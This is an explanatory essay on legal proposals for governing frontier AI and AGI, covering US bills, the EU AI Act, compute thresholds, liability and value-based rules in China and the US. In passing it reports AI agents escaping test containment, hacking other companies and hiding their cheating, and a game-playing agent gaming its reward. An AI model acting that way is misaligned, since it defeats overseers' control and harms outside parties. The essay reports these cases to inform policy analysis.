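# Regulating the path to AGI: proposals for keeping advanced AI aligned with ethical values

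## From training to public use: where law can act on an AI model

Proposals to regulate the path to artificial general intelligence would set legal conditions on how companies build, test and release the most capable AI systems, so that the systems stay safe and act on acceptable values. Legal scholars were publishing such proposals by 2016. By early December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each had a law covering the most capable models. The US Congress had passed none, and debate there centered on three bills: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common design, in which a new regulator inside the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

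Much of the disagreement between these texts is about when legal duties should apply. Developers work on a model for months before the public can use it, and the law can impose a duty at any point in that process.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that exceeds it. There is no agreed test for either. AI systems surpass people at some tasks long before they match them at others, so when a system reaches either level depends on which tasks are counted.

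Legal definitions can put the line somewhere else. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligence, and their summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On that wording the ban covers AGI as well. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported the definition for the Associated Press as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. A system that only equals people would fall under the ban on the first wording and could escape it on the second. (Both versions also catch any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.)

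A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. Since nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, laws usually identify frontier models by a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of its two sponsors.

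An AI system is aligned if its goals and conduct match what its designers, or society, want of it. This can mean that the system does what its operator intends. For example, when told to tidy a database, it does so without deleting difficult records to make the job easier. Alignment can also mean that the system acts on values that people other than the operator could accept. These two meanings conflict when the operator intends harm. A model that writes fraudulent emails for a swindler does what the swindler intends, but the people who receive the emails have good reason to object.

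Both kinds of failure appear in legislators' lists of dangers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares nine legal and voluntary schemes. All the American bills it covers address help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model may give while doing exactly what its user asks. Most also address loss of control, in which the model obeys nobody. The European Union adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A developer can check whether a model follows an operator's intentions by comparing its behavior with the operator's instructions, but checking whether it follows acceptable values requires first deciding whose values count, which no test can settle.

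### One model, from plan to public

A company planning a new frontier model settles the model's size, gathers data and reserves a very large amount of computing capacity. Outsiders have little at stake yet, and the company can still change course easily. At this stage, a law could require the company to give notice of a large training run or to have a safety framework, a written plan for finding and reducing severe risks. It could also require a licence for the run. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts any company that has "initiated training" of a large enough model as a frontier developer, so it can cover a company as soon as the run starts.

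During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how an input becomes an output. Further rounds train the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The developer saves copies along the way and can test them, so a regulator need not wait for the finished product. At this stage, a law could require progress reports, protection of the weights against theft, or a limit on speed. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, to monitor how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. The SAFE AI Act draft goes further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI order companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight.

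Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Evaluators probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for dangerous conduct, such as evading a shutdown command. Every scheme that CSIS compared requires some assessment of risk, but the schemes differ on who should do it. The developer is the obvious candidate but the least independent one; the alternatives are a private auditor or the government. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, objected that the evaluations and audits in one blueprint for a federal law depend on methods that do not yet exist. Setting a legal deadline for a test does not ensure that the test will be informative.

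The company next puts the model to work internally, writing code or running experiments, often before anyone else has access. Outsiders rarely see this stage, which some bills call "internal deployment". A law that starts at public release does not cover it, and events in 2026 made that omission hard to defend. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, spoke of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", which can happen without any customer being involved. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI draft would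 require tests at both points. The FRONTIER Act, in the bill text of 22 July (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), defines catastrophic risk broadly, including harm from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment".

Many companies next give the model to a limited group, such as selected customers or a government agency. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Limited release lets a developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw access, and a law could set conditions on who gets access. According to CSIS, the US government used export controls to do this on 12 June, when a directive blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

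General release is the easiest stage for regulators to identify because it is a public event with a date. By then, the company has spent most of the money and is keenest to earn it back. A law could require the developer to publish its test results or get permission before release. The MONITOR Act would require approval. The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that looks unacceptably dangerous.

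After a model's release, its developer retrains it and connects it to new tools, and customers adapt it to their own purposes, so a test from March may be a poor guide to the version on sale in September. Legislators have responded with duties that continue after release. New York's RAISE Act requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to CSIS. According to the July FRONTIER summary, the operations used in any later "substantial modification" count towards the threshold, so a model can come under the law after its release.

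The last step a law can require is shutting a model down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would also empower the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Such an order works while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. If the developer has published the weights for download, nobody can recall the copies, so the decision made before release is almost the only one that matters for such models.

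### Rules before harm, liability after it

All of these demands apply whether or not the model has hurt anyone. A company that skips a required test breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. Liability, by contrast, requires no tests or paperwork, but if the model injures someone, the victim can sue and a court can make the developer pay. The prospect of paying is supposed to make the developer careful in advance.

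Penalties can blur the distinction. A fine for failing to publish a safety plan is imposed after the failure, but it punishes a company for breaking a rule set in advance, and no victim has to come forward. The same is true of the prison terms of up to 20 years in the Sanders and Casar bill.

Under liability law, a legislator does not have to foresee the danger or know how to measure it, and the developer, who knows the model best, chooses the precautions. Harmless models reach the public without delay. But liability can give developers too little incentive to prevent very large harms. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause damage *H*, the expected damage is *p* × *H*. A developer that can pay at most *A*, where *A* is less than *H*, expects to pay only *p* × *A*. For example, if a company worth $20 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the expected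 damage is $5 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $200 million. If it considers only its own costs, it will refuse any precaution that costs more than $200 million, even one that would remove the whole danger. Economists call a company that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. Insurance requirements can narrow the gap, though no payment can repair the loss from mass deaths. Victims may also struggle to prove which model, or whose use of it, caused the injury.

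Rules that apply beforehand avoid that problem but create others. The regulator has to know what to look for, and it will sometimes delay a safe model or approve a dangerous one. For catastrophic risks, the case for acting beforehand seems to me stronger, but it depends on how reliable the tests are.

Most serious proposals therefore combine the two, but they differ on how one should affect the other. In a 2016 article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they weren't careless. This gives companies a reason to seek certification, but it leaves victims worse off when the agency certifies a system it shouldn't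 have. By contrast, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that compliance with a federal regime should create no immunity and no presumption against liability under state law. The SAFE AI draft pairs its tests with liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties.

### The main proposals by date

CSIS, whose comparison runs to June 2026, found that the heaviest American proposals had failed and that those that became law mostly resembled what companies already did. The newer federal bills are much more demanding. Before the December texts appeared, ARI wrote that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. The SAFE AI draft would require this by making models meet standards that the government sets. The dates of the latest texts come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case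 for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and from congressional announcements that Targeted News Service carried on 2 and 3 December.

| Date | Proposal | In one line | Status on 5 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Scherer's agency | Federal certification of AI systems, with lighter liability as the reward | Academic proposal | Scherer's article |
| 2023 | Calls for licences | OpenAI urged governments to license powerful frontier models | No federal licensing statute | CSIS |
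| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Risk and security duties for the most capable general-purpose models | In force | CSIS |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Safety duties on developers and computing providers, with a shutdown requirement | Dead: Governor Newsom vetoed it | CSIS |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Law | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a 72-hour limit for incident reports | Law | CSIS |
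| June 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI | Companies may give the government access to models before release | Voluntary as written; the administration approves releases in practice | CSIS, Hashim and colleagues |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Transparency, outside audits and incident reports above 10^26 operations | Pending; revised summary of 19 November, with no full text by 29 November | Broadband Breakfast |
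| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development | Not enacted; long odds | Cappelletti |
| 2 December 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal use and before release | Discussion draft | Targeted News Service, Hashim and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | New Senate bill | Targeted News Service, Hashim and colleagues |

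Any federal bill that the current Congress has not passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills, quite possibly with different wording. The state laws are more secure than they looked in the summer. Roll Call reported that the July FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, but none of the three leading bills in their December form would override a stronger state law.

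## Which models and companies the rules would cover

Legislators who write laws for frontier models want to leave most AI alone, so they need a test that picks out a few developers from the thousands of companies that train or adapt models. Existing texts use the amount of computing used in training, the developer's revenue and spending, or the model's capabilities, and some combine these. A badly drawn test can weaken even a strict law, because none of the law's duties apply to models the test excludes.

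### Training compute

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes any trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). American laws and proposals mostly set the threshold at 10^26, ten times as high. The laws of California, New York and Illinois use that figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. So did the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew.

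A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips would need 116 days. A training run of that size requires a data center and a great deal of money, so the threshold exempts universities, hobbyists and almost all businesses without anyone having to examine their models.

Some proposals set far lower thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* addresses the concern that even these limits could fail if developers find ways to improve a model without more training.

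A threshold also needs a rule for which computation counts. The *FRONTIER Act* text of 22 July 2026 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other substantial modification. For example, a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

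This count omits some of the compute used to develop a model. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, once made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that developers now rely heavily on other methods, which regulators often fail to count. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large model's ability, but the July text does not expressly add the large model's compute to the small model's total. Nor does it expressly count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

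### How quickly the compute line erodes

A compute threshold covers a dangerous ability only while that ability takes a large training run to produce. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a model trained with fewer would not legally be a frontier model, even if it were one of the most capable of its time.

The developer of a leading model below the threshold could still fall under the FRONTIER Act, since training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the July text requires a developer's safety framework to apply only to "each frontier model", and the company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model. A covered company could therefore release a leading model below the threshold without applying a safety framework to it or publishing a transparency report.

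Leading models may eventually fall below the compute threshold because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on one numerical scale so they could compare models that had not been evaluated on the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, it will need *C* / *g*^*t* operations after *t* years. At the estimated rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

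That rate is higher than earlier estimates, though Ho and colleagues call it broadly consistent with them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, near the fast end of its evidence, which ranges from a tenfold gain every five years to a tenfold gain every two. In image classification, for instance, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

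| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed now | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Threefold (*International AI Safety Report*) | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 1.6-fold (tenfold in five years) | 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 5 years |

The exact rate matters less than it might appear. If a capability now takes just enough training compute to meet the American threshold, any efficiency gain will bring it below that threshold, and even the slow rate will bring it below the European one within about five years.

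Defenders of compute thresholds reasonably reply that the richest developers also use the new algorithms in their largest training runs, so the most capable models should still be the biggest. They add that by the time smaller models catch up, regulators and the public will have had some experience with the danger. This argument would fail if a developer matched the most capable models without a training run above 10^26 operations.

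### A threshold that the regulator could only raise

The July FRONTIER text partly addresses this. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. If dangerous models came to need only 2 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the compute threshold.

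One argument for raising thresholds is that more companies can afford a training run of any given size as chips get cheaper. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, a large number for rules aimed at a handful of leading developers. A single threshold can't keep covering only the leaders and also keep covering the same level of danger, because the first requires raising it as everyone's training runs grow and the second requires lowering it as training becomes more efficient. The July text states its goal in terms of danger but gives the regulator a power suited to keeping the number of companies small.

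Other texts handle revision differently. The European Commission may amend the EU figure as technology changes and can designate models that fall below it. In the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that September, also starts from 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a stricter or looser definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The June 2026 discussion draft called for the director of CAISI to recommend updates every year from 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and California's law has a similar arrangement. Recommendations help, but at a sixfold yearly gain, the threshold would be off by a factor of 36 if a legislature took two years to act on one.

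### Definitions based on capability

Compute may be a poor measure of a model's ability, so a law could use ability itself to decide whom to cover, but few bills do. The July FRONTIER text defines neither AGI nor superintelligence. S. 2938 defines superintelligence but not AGI. The Sanders and Casar bill also defines superintelligence and would ban it.

Under S. 2938, a system is superintelligent only if it has all of these characteristics, or someone could easily modify it to have them:

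- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behavior.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The definition by Sanders and Casar is much less demanding. A system qualifies if it either matches people across "a broad range" of tasks or is able to disempower humanity. For example, a system might equal professionals in law, medicine, programming and mathematics, but only answer one question at a time and be unable to alter itself. It would be superintelligent under this definition but not under the one in S. 2938, which requires both autonomy and some capacity for self-modification.

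The two bills also use their definitions for different purposes. In S. 2938, the 10^26 threshold determines which developers must take part in a federal testing program. Superintelligence is only something the program would study and prepare options for, so a vague definition of it does limited harm. A ban with criminal penalties needs a more precise definition, because a developer has to know before it starts training whether the ban will cover its model.

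Some models of late 2026 may already qualify. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so. Still, the Sanders and Casar wording covers AGI too, so the bill would outlaw Astra if Brockman was right.

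On a plain reading, the leading models probably meet the Sanders and Casar definition. They match trained people in programming, mathematics, translation and much office work, and the phrase "a broad range" specifies no minimum number. A developer's lawyer would respond that the summary does not say whose performance is the standard. A model can beat the average adult at most written tasks and still fall short of the best specialists in many fields, so a court's ruling could depend on which group it chose for comparison.

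The criteria in S. 2938 are harder to meet. The autonomy requirement is no longer much of an obstacle. Axios described how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. The agents got around human control, but the bill's criterion is the capacity to do so through self-modification. That may not be hard to meet either, since a system need only "potentially" have this capacity. The strongest argument that today's models don't qualify is that the bill requires a system to match people across most domains, including learning. A released model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn on the job as a new employee does.

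Even an agreed definition would need an agreed test. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), showed that letting AI agents use more computing during a task changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. The same model could therefore fall below a legal standard when tested with little computing and above it when tested with more. A statute that defines capability without specifying how much computing to use in the test lets whoever runs the test decide part of the definition. The phrase "can easily be modified" raises a similar problem, since a modification that is easy for a leading laboratory may be impossible for a small company.

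### Compute as a first filter

A capability test also comes too late for duties that start before training, which is the main reason to keep compute thresholds in the law despite their faults. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and inspectors can check the estimate against chips and records without having to define intelligence. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts that thresholds are imperfect but considers them among the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models and trigger further scrutiny.

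It matters that the threshold triggers further scrutiny, because compute is an imperfect guide to risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges that some models trained with a lot of compute may pose little concern, while some trained with little may pose significant risks. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation, but if it misses a dangerous one, that model is not evaluated at all. The first filter should therefore be set low and require little, such as notice of the run and a basic test, with heavier duties for models that do badly. A threshold of 10^26 is too high for this. The EU's 10^25 is closer to the right level, although with sixfold gains it will not remain suitable for long.

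### Revenue and spending

Under the FRONTIER Act, once a company has trained a model above the compute threshold, the extent of its duties depends on the combined finances of the company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it.

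| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents, such as theft of the weights |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
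| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government |

The spending test was new in the July version. The June draft reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. It also exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The July version dropped that exemption, so a company with no revenue can be a frontier developer. Its spending test includes money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company classifies it in its accounts.

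A spending test keeps a developer under the law as long as its budget stays large, even if its algorithms become more efficient. It also suits some of the dangers better, because protecting weights from thieves and supervising agents used internally depend on how the company behaves, and one careless laboratory may have many models. A developer that has spent $10 billion can also afford an assessor, while a start-up might not survive the cost. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that the bill leaves the assessment of very large developers to licensed outside bodies and sets no detailed technical standards in the statute.

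But the July text loses much of this advantage because every tier begins with the compute threshold. A company could earn $6 billion and spend $12 billion on AI over three years, and train twenty models with 8 × 10^25 operations each, using sixteen times the threshold in total. Because no single model exceeds the threshold, the company would not even count as a frontier developer, and its spending would not be considered. Yet the models could be very capable. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 8 × 10^25 operations achieve what took 4.8 × 10^26 a year earlier.

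Requiring both revenue and spending leaves another gap. A laboratory that raises $20 billion from investors and works towards superintelligence without selling or releasing anything has no revenue, so it stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. Because it releases no models, it doesn't have to produce transparency reports either, and has few duties beyond reporting incidents. Its parent company's revenue could lift it into a higher tier, but the July definition of "affiliate" refers only to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns the laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting error that would be easy to fix.

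According to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan's November revision came out as a summary with the full text to follow, so the July figures remain the latest in actual bill language. The bill would be much better with a small change to cover any developer that passes either the compute threshold or the spending threshold, and to apply the safety framework to all of that developer's most capable models, whatever their compute. This would burden small companies very little, since hardly any spend $1 billion on AI. It would still miss a small company that cheaply distills a dangerous model from someone else's, which no test of spending or training compute is likely to catch.

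## Writing ethical values into law

A law that covers the right models must also state what it requires of them. The American bills mostly list dangers to prevent, such as help with weapons. A legislature could go further and name the values a model must act on. China has done this, the European Union has done it in part, and the US government does it for the models it buys.

A hypothetical request will help compare these attempts. Country A licenses online casinos and lets them advertise. Country B bans gambling, which most people there consider ruinous. A casino in A asks a model to write personal messages to tempt back customers who quit after heavy losses. The messages are legal in A, where most people think adults should be free to gamble. But some of the customers will probably lose their savings, and a few now live in B.

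### From a value to a model's behavior

Reasonable people disagree about values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that even finding the true moral theory would not end the disagreement, because whoever found it could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on people who were not convinced. Gabriel looks instead for a fair way to choose principles.

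One option is to use principles that people already share, even if for different reasons, and human rights are the best candidate. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, settle few cases, while rights to goods such as health care would settle more and have less support. The casino threatens nobody with violence, so only the more disputed rights could be used to stop it.

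Gabriel also considers the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. They would probably want protection from the messages in case they turned out to be compulsive gamblers, but they might instead turn out to be casual gamblers who would enjoy the offer. It is unclear how to weigh these possibilities.

People could also vote. This gives the result legitimacy, but Gabriel notes that every method of combining individual rankings has flaws. For example, suppose that three groups of equal size rank three ways for a model to respond to the casino:

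- Group 1 would most like the model to refuse, then to comply with a warning to the customers, then simply to comply.
- Group 2 prefers the warning, then simple compliance, then refusal.
- Group 3 prefers simple compliance, then refusal, and likes the warning least because it finds lectures insulting.

Two of the three groups prefer refusal to a warning, two prefer a warning to simple compliance, and two prefer simple compliance to refusal. Whichever response the law requires, a majority would prefer another.

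Even if a legislature agrees on a value, such as respect for human autonomy, people will disagree about what it requires. The casino's lawyer will argue that autonomy means letting adults decide how to spend their money. A public health lawyer will answer that the messages work on a compulsion and so violate autonomy. Both readings are sensible. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed substantially over what these words meant. "Fairness", for instance, might apply only to how a system reaches its decisions, or also to who gains from them.

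More detailed wording helps, but nobody can list every case in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the problem to writing a contract. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because breaking it could lead to a claim for damages, a bad reputation or embarrassment. In effect, courts and social norms add the missing term to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

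Adding a rule about vases would not fix the robot. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, the worker should let the vase break. If the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will make them sicker, perhaps the worker should not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that writing a community's values into an AI is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They would rather build systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against doing it.

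Current models have some of this ability. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared language models' judgments of negligence with people's. Both the models and human jurors gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. Other comparisons found differences between models and people. But even perfect prediction would not settle the casino's request, since the model would predict approval in A and condemnation in B.

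The last obstacle is that developers train values into a model rather than writing them in as code. They reward some outputs over others, and the model learns whatever earns the reward. OpenAI once trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and refused to draw a "white couple". Google had trained it to show a range of people and said it had not intended these results. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues stress in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that no known method guarantees that a model will acquire even the aims its developer wants. A law can therefore require a developer to try to teach a model a value, or require the model to pass a test, but it cannot ensure that the model holds the value.

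### The European Union: seven principles and what became of them

In April 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set out seven requirements and had no legal force. The preamble to the AI Act of 2024 lists all seven and describes them as non-binding, but the Act's articles make several of them legal duties.

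| Requirement of 2019 | In the AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Duty: people must be able to supervise a high-risk system and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Duty: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems; risk reduction for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Privacy and data governance | Duty on the quality of data for high-risk systems; privacy mostly left to existing law |
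| Transparency | Duty: instructions and records for high-risk systems; chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly a duty: checks for bias in data; inclusive design is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly an aspiration: voluntary codes, though developers of general-purpose models must document energy use |
| Accountability | Duty in part: quality management, and assessments of the effect on fundamental rights for some users |

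The requirements that became legal duties were mostly those an inspector could check. An inspector can look for a stop button, a log or a bias report, but has no obvious way to check for societal well-being.

Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which companies and public bodies use for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and, if it is one of the most capable, assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to fundamental rights. But the model does not have to be fair in any broad sense, which leaves the developer to decide, at least at first, what it should do when values conflict.

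If country A were in the EU, the casino's messages would not fall in the high-risk category. But the Act does ban AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. A court would have to decide whether a gambling compulsion counts as a disability, or heavy debt as an economic situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect gaps to be closed this way, but courts are slow, and the casino could send many messages before the ruling.

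### China: values with a pass mark

China's Interim Measures of July 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The twelve values include democracy, freedom, equality, justice and patriotism. Most of these terms could also appear in a European charter. Developers can infer very little from them about what a chatbot may say, and learn this instead from the filing process and its tests.

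Zou and Zhang explain that the Measures apply to public-facing services, not to models a company uses internally. A company must file with the authorities before it launches a public service that could influence opinion. Under the technical rules in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, it must also assess the service's safety and submit a report. Officials also test models themselves. Euronews (2024) reported in July, citing the *Financial Times*, that the Cyberspace Administration of China was testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies with questions about political topics and President Xi Jinping.

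The technical rules of 2024 list 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values, among them inciting people to overthrow the political system, damaging the country's image and undermining national unity. The rules thus replace twelve abstract words with a list of forbidden outputs, which a company can test for. The translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from a research center at Georgetown University, includes separate banks of questions for the company to prepare. The main figures are these:

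| What the test checks | Size of question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers legitimate questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Without the last test, a developer could do well by making its model refuse everything. The newer national standard, GB/T 45654, still includes the limit, according to the technology firm Tech Jack Solutions.

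Companies also have to clean the training data. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes filtering at several stages, with separate definitions for 11 types of "illegal" information and nine types of "unhealthy" information.

China's approach deals with most of the difficulties above. The state settles disagreements about values by decree, and officials test what the model says without needing to know what it learned. The casino case is also easy to settle, because gambling is illegal in mainland China and a compliant model should refuse to advertise it. The serious drawback is that the state can use the same method to censor history. Popular chatbots decline questions about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, as Euronews noted.

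The rules' clarity has limits. One company said its model failed the first round of testing for reasons the company could not work out, then passed later after some guesswork. A 90 per cent pass mark allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, and a tactless remark counts the same as an incitement to violence. The rules set precise numbers only for content, while the only instruction to providers on the long-term risks of AI is to "pay close attention".

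### The United States: neutrality as a condition of sale

The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarizes the neutrality rule as barring developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs. The order exempts judgments that the user asks for or can readily see, and it allows exceptions for national security systems.

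Contracts enforce these principles. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains that a vendor who fails to comply, and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. Vendors can show neutrality with documents such as system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and test results, without having to hand over the model's weights.

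The order responded to a real concern. O'Keefe and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots expressed political views closest to the center left, and the Gemini pictures had embarrassed Google a year earlier. But the order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, which is itself a political judgment. The Foundation opposes the order and calls its implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

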